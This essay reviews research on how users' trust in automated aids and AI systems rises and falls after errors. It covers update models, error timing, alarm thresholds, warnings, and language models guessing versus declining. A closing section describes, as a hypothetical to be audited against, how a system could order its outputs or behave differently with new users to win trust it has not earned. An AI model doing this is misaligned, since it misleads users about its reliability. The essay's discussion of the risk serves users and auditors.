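Trust after a trial depends largely on trust before it, adjusted for what the system has just done. John Lee and Neville Moray built a model of this kind in 1992, using data from people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants' trust rose slowly while a pump worked and fell sharply on the two trials when it failed. A simple rule for adjusting trust can reproduce much of the conflict over timing, because it can make an early error look worse on one measure and a late error on another. But such a rule needs additions to explain why an early error sometimes puts people off a system for a long time.

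### What one success or failure does

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, directly measured how trust changes from one trial to the next. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 memory trials. In each trial they saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, saw which one an automated aid recommended, and could then keep or change their answer. After learning whether their final answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the participant.

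| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Failures lowered trust about three times as much as successes raised it, a pattern researchers call negativity bias. For example, when people were right both before and after seeing the recommendation, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and right advice raised it by 1.2. The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of these changes, so the less reliable aids seem to have ended up with lower trust because they failed more often.

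Wrong advice also reduced trust more when it led to a wrong final answer. Among people whose first answer was right, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong picture and by 3.7 if they didn't (*p* = 0.01). Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias. But participants chose whether to switch, and those who trusted the aid more were presumably more willing to follow it, so they may have had more trust to lose. After right advice, the final answer made no significant difference to how much trust changed.

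People also seem to compare the aid with themselves, which Yang and colleagues call a contrast effect. Right advice raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong than when it had been right (1.9 points against 1.2). Wrong advice lowered trust more when the first answer had been right (5.0 points against 4.2), but this difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* supports the pattern for wrong advice, since pharmacists lost the most trust when the AI objected to a bottle they had correctly accepted.

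The contrast effect may be sensible, because an aid that is right where the person was wrong has shown that it can improve on the person's own answers, while an aid that confirms a correct answer has not.

The first row of the table is a case of incorrect reassurance. There were only two pictures to choose from, so the aid must have recommended the same wrong one that the participant chose. Incorrect reassurance reduced trust the most among the students who matched rotated shapes, but it did not do so here.

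### Whether failures really count for more

Trust that falls more after a failure than it rises after a success isn't necessarily biased. Suppose someone estimates an aid's reliability from a tally of 30 successes in 40 trials, or 75%. One more success raises the estimate to 75.6%, and one more failure lowers it to 73.2%. The fall is three times the rise, much as in the memory experiment, although this person gives successes and failures equal weight. The failure changes the estimate more because failures are more informative about an aid that usually succeeds.

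A model by Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, helps separate the two explanations. It treats trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed amount, *s*, to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount, *f*, to *b*. The model is therefore a tally in which failures can weigh more than successes. As the tally grows, each new trial changes it less, so trust settles down. If the system's reliability is *r*, trust settles at:

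long-run trust = *rs* / [*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

When *s* and *f* are equal, this is *r*, and a user who watches long enough becomes perfectly calibrated. When *f* is larger than *s*, trust stays below reliability permanently.

In the memory experiment, mean trust after the last trial was 57, 74 and 82 for the aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If trust had settled by then, and if the ratings can be read as the percentage of the time people expected the aid to be right, the formula implies that failures weighed between 1.4 and 2.0 times as much as successes. That suggests a negativity bias, but a weaker one than the three-to-one ratio of the raw changes. Both assumptions are rough, especially the second, because people rated how much they trusted the aid, not how often they thought it was right.

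Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had rated their trust after each of 100 trials, in which they steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. For each person, Guo and Yang estimated the starting values of *a* and *b* and the weights of a success and a failure, drawing on data from the other 38. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly smaller than the errors of earlier models. They also identified three types of people, which they call the Bayesian decision maker, the oscillator and the disbeliever.

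The model records only whether the system succeeded, so a false alarm has the same effect as a miss, and a harmless error the same effect as a dangerous one. A simple extension would give each kind of error its own weight, which would let researchers estimate directly how much more one kind reduces trust than another.

### Ten trials under two rules

A tally gives every trial equal weight, but people may give older trials less. The example below compares a rule of each kind over ten trials, with a single failure on either the first or the last. The numbers are invented for illustration.

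Under the counting rule, which follows Guo and Yang's model, *a* starts at 6 and *b* at 4, so trust starts at 0.60. A success adds 1 to *a* and a failure adds 3 to *b*. If the first trial is a failure, trust drops to 6/13, or 0.46, and a success on the second trial raises it to 7/14, or 0.50.

Under the fading rule, trust also starts at 0.60. It moves 10% of the way to 1 after a success and 30% of the way to 0 after a failure. A failure on the first trial lowers it to 0.42, and a success on the second trial raises it by a tenth of the 0.58 between it and 1, to 0.48.

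| | Counting, failure first | Counting, failure last | Fading, failure first | Fading, failure last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after trial 1 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Trust after trial 5 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Trust after trial 10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Average over ten trials | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Immediate fall at the failure | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

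If researchers averaged the ten ratings, the early failure would appear more harmful under either rule. If they asked for only a final rating, they would find no difference under the counting rule, but the late failure would appear more harmful under the fading rule. So a learner who follows the fading rule can show both a primacy effect and a recency effect, depending on which measure the researchers use.

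The immediate fall in trust also depends on the rule. With the counting rule, the late failure lowers trust less than the early one (0.11 against 0.14) because a single failure counts for less in a longer record. With the fading rule, it lowers trust more (0.25 against 0.18) because each failure removes 30% of current trust, and trust is higher by then.

Comparing ratings from before and after a failure would therefore be a good way to tell which rule people follow. In the driving simulator, ratings dropped more at the late zigzag, which fits the fading rule, but nobody tested that difference.

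### Which timing results the rules explain

Both rules explain the lower average trust after early errors in the insect, housing and driving experiments. The fading rule also explains why Freel's and Mesters's participants tended to give lower final ratings when the errors came late. Neither rule explains why mild errors hardly mattered to Freel's participants, but a rule in which trust fell further after more severe errors would.

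The entomologists' lower final estimates of accuracy after early errors are harder to explain. The counting rule predicts no effect of order, and the fading rule predicts higher estimates after early errors. Perhaps the early errors changed how the experts judged the later labels. Without feedback, an expert who had already decided that the classifier was unreliable could have counted doubtful labels as errors.

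The two rules alone also don't explain the lasting fall in dependence after an early error in *When Algorithms Err*. In the example, trust takes longer to return to its previous level after a late failure than after an early one under both rules. It takes 12 successes rather than 5 under the counting rule, and 10 rather than 4 under the fading rule.

A threshold for using the system would help explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues note that earlier research, including Lee and Moray's, found that operators use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the task. Suppose that a person in the example consults the system only when trust is at least 0.55. Under both rules, the early failure pushes trust below that level for three trials, while the late failure never does. Trust falls after either failure, but use falls only after the early one, as Kahr and colleagues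 found with legal cases.

The threshold could also make a brief loss of trust last. A person who stops consulting a system may stop seeing its successes, and under either rule trust cannot rise again without them. This would happen more often after early errors, before trust has risen well above the threshold. This explanation would also fit the finding that timing no longer mattered when users had more control over the predictions.

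No experiment has tested this combination of an updating rule and a threshold. A direct test would show half of the participants the system's answer after every trial, even when they had not asked for it. If people lose trust permanently because they stop looking at the system's answers, only those participants should recover from an early error.

### An aid that improves without anyone noticing

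The clearest example of trust failing to recover is an experiment described by the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University. An aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, but trust fell throughout, even after the aid had stopped making mistakes.

Both illustrative rules get this wrong. If reliability rises by ten percentage points every 50 trials, the counting rule predicts that trust will drop to 0.28 in the first 50 trials and then climb to 0.50. The fading rule predicts that trust will end near 1.

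The rules depend on people seeing each success and failure, but these participants received no direct feedback. The lab suggests that they learned early on to ignore the aid, whose advice was at first no better than chance, and so couldn't tell that it had improved. The same problem follows an early error, and it explains why trust didn't recover. It doesn't fully explain why trust kept falling, since people who ignore the aid should have no new reason to trust it less. Participants may still have noticed when the aid disagreed with them, and mistaken some of their own errors for the aid's.

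The lab also ran a version in which the aid started at 70% reliability and reached 100% by the fourth of six blocks. Participants again received no feedback, and their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. A poor start may therefore matter more than the lack of feedback. However, the lab tested the two groups in separate experiments, and trust in the first block was lower in the group whose aid started at 70%.

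People who see the outcomes can regain trust. According to *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), outcome feedback generally increased trust over time when the AI performed accurately. If following the AI had just backfired, trust dropped on the next task, and people's own predictions also tended to be worse. These findings come from exploratory analyses, but they fit a rule in which trust rises in small steps and occasionally falls by a larger amount.

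### Answers that are wrong and confident

But feedback doesn't guarantee that trust recovers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they were correct.

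Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide, at 45% to 85% for right answers and 20% to 55% for wrong ones. One group saw only answers like these. Another saw ten of them, then five wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. The first group bet about 7 cents on average and the second about 5 cents, and the gap remained long after the confident wrong answers had stopped.

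A third group saw five right answers with confidence of 40% or less in place of the confident errors. These answers lowered bets less than the errors did but reduced later earnings nearly as much, so confidence that is too low can do lasting harm even when the answers are right. Participants earned about 5.2 cents per question with no misleading answers, 4.2 after the underconfident ones and 4.0 after the confident errors.

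Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Mean bet up to question 40 | Mean bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
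| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no significant effect on bets, and nine errors lowered them no more than five did. Towards the end, people who had seen five or more confident errors improved again at judging the answers, but their bets hardly rose.

That is slower than either illustrative rule predicts. After 25 good answers, the fading rule would remove 93% of the loss and the counting rule about 40%. The counting rule would remove about half after 45. The observed gap between no errors and five errors did not shrink, going from 1.2 cents to 1.5 cents.

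One reason may be that five misleading answers in a row look like a temporary malfunction, which could return without warning. A person who suspects this has good reason to keep bets low for a long time. A single trust score that rises and falls can't represent that suspicion.

The bets also measure something narrower than trust in the system, because participants bet on their own judgement of each answer. Someone convinced that the system was wrong could bet the full 10 cents, so low bets suggest that people no longer knew how to interpret the confidence figures, rather than that they thought the answers were bad.

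### Advice that gets worse and then better

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tracked trust through a temporary drop in the accuracy of advice. Across four experiments at Paderborn University, 131 people classified 216 images, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others separated photographs from AI-generated pictures. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 trials. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 trials, before returning to 90% for the last 72.

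The paper's abstract reports that trust rose after the advice got worse, but its results, discussion and conclusion all report that trust fell and did not recover. The published coefficient doesn't show which is correct, because its sign would mean a rise under the weights printed in the paper, but Peters and Scharlau interpret it as a fall. A fall is more likely, since three sections agree on it and it would be odd for trust to rise as the advice's accuracy dropped to 45%.

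If trust did fall, the result helps us choose between the two rules. Participants rated their trust five times, and the table shows what each rule predicts for someone who notices every error.

| Rating after trial | Stage of the session | Counting rule | Fading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Good advice | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 96 | First block of worse advice completed | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 144 | End of the worse advice | 0.50 | 0.21 |
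| 192 | Good advice again | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 216 | End of the session | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Peters and Scharlau found no clear change in trust at the second rating, a clear fall at the third, and no clear change afterwards. The counting rule fits this much better than the fading rule, which predicts a full recovery by the fourth rating. A fading rule with a longer memory would fit better, so the result is evidence only against rapid forgetting. Peters and Scharlau did not directly test whether participants could recognise wrong advice.

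Behaviour did recover. Participants' sensitivity (*d′*) fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was worse, then returned to 2.0, and they reported using the advice as much as before. They seem to have trusted the AI less but still found it worth following, as would happen if their trust remained higher than their confidence in their own answers.

The experiments also tested a warning. Before the second session, some participants read that the AI could make obvious errors, that their own intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The others read only that the AI was very good but could make some errors. The warning did not help. Advice improved *d′* by 0.85 among warned participants and by 0.89 among the others. Warned participants accepted wrong advice about as often (44% against 46%) and benefited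 slightly less from correct advice.

### Two sets of medical cases

The most recent study shows how much trial-to-trial changes in trust can vary even when the number of errors is the same. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations*, a pilot experiment, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) randomly assigned 59 nurses and nine physicians to one of two series of 21 fictional patients. In each series, ten of the AI's recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, answered three questions about their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been right.

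After adjusting for which recommendations were wrong, trust on a seven-point scale fell by 0.056 points per case in series A and stayed level in series B. A pure counting rule can't explain this difference, because both series had the same numbers of successes and failures. The fading rule could produce some difference, because the order of right and wrong recommendations differed after the eighth case.

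But the series also differed in the patients they described, and only series B had a time limit (45 seconds per case). The clinicians in series B also happened to be more experienced; 25 of 34 had worked for over ten years, compared with 13 of 34 in series A. The study can't show which of these differences mattered.

The ratings also combine trust in the system with judgments of the current recommendation, which the updating rules keep separate. In series A, mean trust fell from 5.38 at the fourth case to 3.56 at the fifth, where the first wrong recommendation appeared. Participants gave the fifth rating before learning that the recommendation was wrong, and all earlier recommendations had been right. The fall must therefore reflect how the recommendation looked, not the AI's record. A clinician can think well of a system and still doubt one of its recommendations, and a rule that tracks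 only past results cannot account for that doubt.

Clinicians did not always reject recommendations they doubted. On average, they rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than right ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748).

Some trust seemed to carry over. A trust rating one point higher on one case went with a rating about 0.27 points higher on the next, after adjustment for the correctness of the current recommendation and other factors. Choudhury and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect each person's stable habits in using the scale.

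How much trust carries over from one trial to the next may also depend on what the system displays. In the 2025 pharmacist experiment, Kim and colleagues found that consecutive trust ratings were less closely related when the AI showed a histogram of its uncertainty. The pharmacists apparently relied more on the information about each case and less on their earlier opinion of the AI. If so, a past error should affect the next decision less when a system gives people good evidence about the current case.

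## What can designers do to keep trust in line with reliability after errors?

Ideally, an error lowers trust only in the kind of output that failed, and only as much as the error is evidence of unreliability. One error is weaker evidence when the user has already seen more of that output. Someone who has seen the simulated airport scanner raise 80 alarms, 48 of them true, should expect 60% of its alarms to be true. One more false alarm should lower that estimate only to 59% (48 of 81). For someone who has seen ten alarms, six of them true, it should lower the estimate from 60% to 55% (6 of 11).

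Neither user has much reason to change what they expect when the scanner is silent. A false alarm can mean that silence is safer than the user thought, if a low threshold caused the alarm, or less safe, if a poor sensor did.

Designers can't keep trust in line with reliability using a single trust score. The scanner is right on 91% of bags, but only 60% of its alarms are right, compared with 96% of its silences. A user who expects both to be right 91% of the time looks perfectly calibrated overall, but trusts the alarms far too much and the silences slightly too little. Raising or lowering this user's overall trust would bring one closer to the scanner's reliability and move the other further away. Designers therefore need to ask users how many out of ten alarms they expect to be right, and ask the same about silences separately.

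Designers also need to record what users do. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from an AI system. Their trust ratings were only weakly correlated with their behaviour.

### Setting the alarm threshold by cost

The threshold is the designer's most direct control over which errors users see. If a needless response costs *c* and a missed danger costs *m*, an aid should raise an alarm whenever the probability of danger is greater than:

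*c* / (*c* + *m*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless search, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

Zuniga and colleagues' four aids show how much the choice of threshold matters, because they have similar sensitivity but different thresholds. The table gives each aid's expected errors in 1,000 cases, 120 of them dangerous. The last three columns total these errors, counting a miss as equal to 1, 5 or 20 false alarms.

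| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 15% | 10.8 | 132 | 45% | 143 | 186 | 348 |
| 85% | 10% | 18 | 88 | 54% | 106 | 178 | 448 |
| 75% | 5% | 30 | 44 | 67% | 74 | 194 | 644 |
| 67% | 3% | 39.6 | 26.4 | 75% | 66 | 224 | 818 |

When a miss costs 20, the best of the four aids is the one whose alarms are wrong more than half the time. A designer who chose the strictest aid instead, to protect users' trust in alarms, would more than double the total cost.

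But these totals hold only if users act on every alarm, and frequent false alarms make that less likely. If users ignored every alarm, the 120 misses would cost 2,400. Acting on every alarm from the most sensitive aid would save 2,052 of that. But if users ignored more than about 5% of its alarms at random, it would cost more than the next aid in the table would with full compliance. So the threshold with the lowest calculated total may not be the best in use, and a designer has to measure compliance to find out. When people can check an alarm, they tend to do so instead of ignoring it, as Sanchez argued, and then the main drawback of a low threshold is the time spent checking.

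Changing the threshold cannot make up for a sensor that distinguishes poorly between danger and safety. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%.

### Graded alarms

A designer can also use several thresholds at once. Suppose one sensor could run at any of the four settings above. It could show "danger" when the evidence passes the strictest threshold and "warning" when the evidence passes the lowest but not the strictest. Of 1,000 cases, about 107 would produce a "danger" message and 134 a "warning". The danger would be real in 75% of the first group and 21% of the second. With only the lowest threshold, the same 241 cases would all produce the same alarm, which would be right 45% of the time. Users of the graded alarm can respond at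 once to "danger" and check a "warning" first, and a false "warning" gives them little reason to doubt the next "danger".

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a 2026 study of subway security, suggests that this helps only up to a point. Participants searched X-ray images of baggage, 30% of which contained a target. Depending on the participant, the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Everyone used both a two-level alarm ("danger" or "safe") and a four-level one ("danger", "warning", "possible-safe" or "safe").

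With the two-level alarm, participants' sensitivity (*d′*) increased with reliability. With the four-level alarm, it increased from 70% to 80% reliability but fell at 90%. The researchers conclude that graded messages help people overrule a less reliable aid but add needless decisions when the aid is nearly always right.

After exclusions, the experiment had only 18 participants, six at each level of reliability. A weak group at 90% can't easily explain the drop, because those six people had the best results of all with the two-level alarm. But six people are too few to show where graded alarms stop helping.

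Participants whose aid was 90% reliable expressed the most trust in another design, which hid every image the aid judged safe and forwarded only the suspicious ones. That trust would be hard to keep in line with the aid's reliability, because screeners would have no way to learn of its misses. If the aid erred equally often on bags with and without targets, three of every 30 targets would never reach the screener. The researchers also propose an aid that switches between alarm types as its reliability changes. Its users would have to relearn what each message means after every switch, a burden the study didn't measure.

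Designers can also display the aid's confidence, but results have been mixed. Showing confidence as a histogram sometimes lowered pharmacists' trust in correct advice, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that information about confidence did not make people's use of automation more accurate.

### Warning people about errors in advance

People who know that a system will make errors may check its output more carefully. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this using an invented disease. Participants classified tissue samples as positive or negative by whether they had more dark or more light cells, which people can do well unaided. An AI system labelled the first 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants then classified 25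 samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, 64 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read neither.

| | Told "20% wrong" | Told "80% correct" | Told neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on samples the AI mislabelled | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| Errors on the same kind of sample, without the AI | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| Estimate of the AI's error rate (really 17%) | 27% | 35% | 22% |

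Participants who saw the "20% wrong" message followed wrong advice less often than those given no information, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials (*p* = 0.022). Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but their comparison of the two messages doesn't support this, since the difference in that half was not significant (*p* = 0.997). The groups also did not differ significantly after the AI's help was withdrawn.

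A general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also worked in the second experiment, with 198 people. In the third, with 243, it gave some protection against bad advice, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone. A warning may therefore not be enough to make an aid worth using.

Some participants saw the AI make false positives and others saw it make false negatives, but the kind of error had no reliable effect on how many errors participants made. Students in the first experiment made more errors when the AI's mistakes were false positives, so Vicente and Matute tested the difference again in the other two experiments and found no significant effect. The AI labelled every sample, so participants saw a wrong label with both kinds of mistake.

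Warnings could also make people reject good advice. That didn't happen in the first experiment, where the groups did equally well on samples the AI labelled correctly. But those samples were so easy that people hardly needed the advice, and warned people might do worse in a harder task. Peters and Scharlau's instruction to stay sceptical brought no benefit, perhaps because their participants found wrong advice harder to recognise.

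A more general lesson from the table's bottom row is that users need to know where a system fails as well as how often. Students who had read nothing about errors gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, but they also followed its wrong advice most often. All ten errors were on samples that were close to even, so a warning to check those samples should have helped more than a percentage, but none of the three experiments tested one.

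### Judging reliability from experience

A warning goes out of date when the system changes, so users also have to judge reliability from what they see. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines how this judgement depends on how much of a system people have seen and how noticeable its errors are. The study assesses whether people's estimates are calibrated and whether they rise and fall with real reliability (sensitivity).

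Someone can do well on one and badly on the other. A user who always guesses ten points too low is sensitive but poorly calibrated. Underestimates of this sort are common with imperfect aids, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, and all three of Vicente and Matute's groups thought the AI erred more often than it did. (The estimate of 35% from students told "80% correct" may be partly an accident. Their answers varied widely, and some may have entered the AI's accuracy instead of its error rate.)

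Because errors are rare, a small drop in an aid's reliability is hard to detect over a few trials. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses how 60 people detected an unannounced drop of five or ten percentage points in an aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability. For example, an aid with 90% reliability makes two errors in 20 trials on average, and one with 85% reliability makes three. But an aid that had stayed at 90% would still make three or more errors in 20 trials about a third of the time, so even a user who noticed every error couldn't tell whether the reliability had changed. Over 100 trials, the averages are ten and 15 errors, and an unchanged aid would make 15 or more only about 7% of the time.

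People who overlook some errors, as they often do with misses, would need even longer. The system could keep count for them and display how many of its last 100 alarms and how many of its last 100 silences were right, which would give users the two figures they need instead of one overall score. The figure for silences is harder to get, because somebody has to find out what the aid missed, for instance by searching a random sample of the bags it didn't flag.

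### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

A system can adjust the information it gives each person to how much they trust it at the moment. In the *Adjust for Trust* experiments, each participant solved 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant and rated their trust in it after each one. Some participants answered school science questions, and others were doctors who chose a diagnosis based on a list of symptoms.

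The doctors' errors depended on how much they trusted the AI. When the AI disagreed with their diagnosis and was wrong, they accepted its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When the AI disagreed and was right, they rejected its answer 68% of the time if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The AI therefore gave reasons for its answer when trust was low, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced wrong acceptances and rejections by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of their decisions by up to 20%.

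Forced pauses also made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but had no effect on how often they rejected correct advice. This is probably because someone who doubts the AI needs a reason to reconsider, and a pause doesn't give them one.

These are the best results from several settings, with only 20 or 30 people per condition. The method also requires a measure of the user's trust. The researchers couldn't infer trust accurately enough from people's behavior, and few people would agree to rate a program after every decision at work.

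The assistant also tracks only one overall trust score. After a run of false alarms, a scanner built this way would present reasons to trust it both when it raised an alarm and when it didn't, even though users have good reason to doubt the alarms. Low trust is sometimes justified, and an assistant that presents its strongest case when trust is low may restore trust that users were right to withdraw.

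An easier way to make people think is to have them answer before they see the advice. Spillner and colleagues found no evidence that this reduced acceptance of wrong predictions, which rose in their task. Their participants saw only four wrong predictions out of 15 and never learned the outcomes, so the result may not hold where people get feedback. Explanations raised trust ratings only among people who had answered first, so designers can't assume that a measure will have the same effect when they combine it with another.

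### Whether a language model should guess or decline

When a language model may be wrong about a fact, it can guess or decline to answer, so it needs a threshold much as the scanner does. If a correct answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −*L*, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines. That makes *L* equal to 1 and the threshold 50%. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a correct one did good, as might be true of a drug dose, the threshold would be 90%.

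Leading AI models respond very differently when they can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the share of these questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

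A hallucination rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The published scores allow a fuller comparison of two models, because the test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered 22% wrongly, which works out to a hallucination rate of 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. When the models gave a full answer, Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong about 7% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 about 24%.

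Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about nine more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. On this test, it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. Which model deserves more trust also depends on whether the user can spot a wrong answer.

A model's tendency to guess can also change from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate of guessing fell from 92% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Someone who had correctly learned how far to trust the older model's answers would have trusted the newer model's answers too little.

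Declining differs slightly from a miss. A scanner's silence implies that the bag is safe, but a model that declines implies nothing about the answer, so the user knows to look elsewhere. The user still goes without help, and may resent that. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a chatbot's responses to 18 general questions. The chatbot declined none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and half of the answers it gave were false.

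People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though people rated them less accurate than correct ones. On a five-point scale, a refusal without an explanation scored about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were more common. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on such ratings may learn to guess.

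Refusals didn't lower people's overall opinion of the chatbot, which included how trustworthy and reliable it seemed. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who preferred the chatbot that never refused. Refusals also didn't make the chatbot's other answers seem more accurate, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign that users don't see refusal as a mark of care. But the refusals in this experiment replaced correct and false answers equally, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group, and participants were right not to give a refusing chatbot extra credit. The experiment can't show how people would respond to a chatbot that refused mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong, which is the purpose of refusing.

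It also can't show how one refusal affects trust in the next answer, because the order was random. No published experiment appears to compare the drop in trust after a wrong answer with the drop after a refusal when people learn which answers were wrong. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help, but it studied requests that a model refuses on safety grounds, not questions it can't answer.

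The missing evidence matters because users notice every refusal but may never discover a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that even a model that is always wrong can stay persuasive when users get no feedback. So if nobody checks the answers, a model that guesses may well keep more trust than one that declines to answer, even though it deserves less.

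### Ordering outputs to win trust

A firm could use findings about timing to raise trust without making its system more accurate. In their experiment, Vicente and Matute kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten trials so that a bad first impression wouldn't distort their results. A firm could get the same effect by giving new users easy cases, by making its model decline more often in the first few sessions, or by asking for a rating just after a run of successes.

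Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, and a normal workload contains equal numbers of each, so its overall reliability is 80%. A new user who gets 40 easy questions first will see about 38 correct answers and reasonably expect 95% accuracy. When the hard questions arrive, the user will accept advice that is wrong 35% of the time, even though the assistant has not changed and nobody has told the user anything false.

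Early errors do more to put people off using a system, while late ones may do more to lower final ratings. A firm that wanted both continued use and good reviews would therefore try to keep errors in the middle of the interaction.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a similar weakness in a model of how people learn when to use automation. In the model, people's expectations come from their memories of the system's performance and the cues on its display, and tampering with either can miscalibrate those expectations. A firm could abuse explanations in the same way by using only half of the method in *Adjust for Trust*, giving supporting reasons when trust is low but leaving out the counter-arguments the method provides when trust is high.

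None of these studies shows that a firm has done this. An easy start can also be honest teaching. Vicente and Matute's practice trials began in order of difficulty, with feedback after each answer. An easy start is deceptive when users take the early results as a fair sample. A firm can prevent that by telling users that harder cases will follow and how often the system fails on them.

An auditor could put the same questions to new and long-standing accounts and compare how often the system errs or declines to answer. That would expose a model that behaves differently with newcomers, but not a firm that chooses which cases newcomers see. Only the firm's own records could reveal that. Giving users more control over how they use each prediction might also limit the harm from either practice, since *When Algorithms Err* found that the timing of errors had no significant effect on dependence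 when people had that control.
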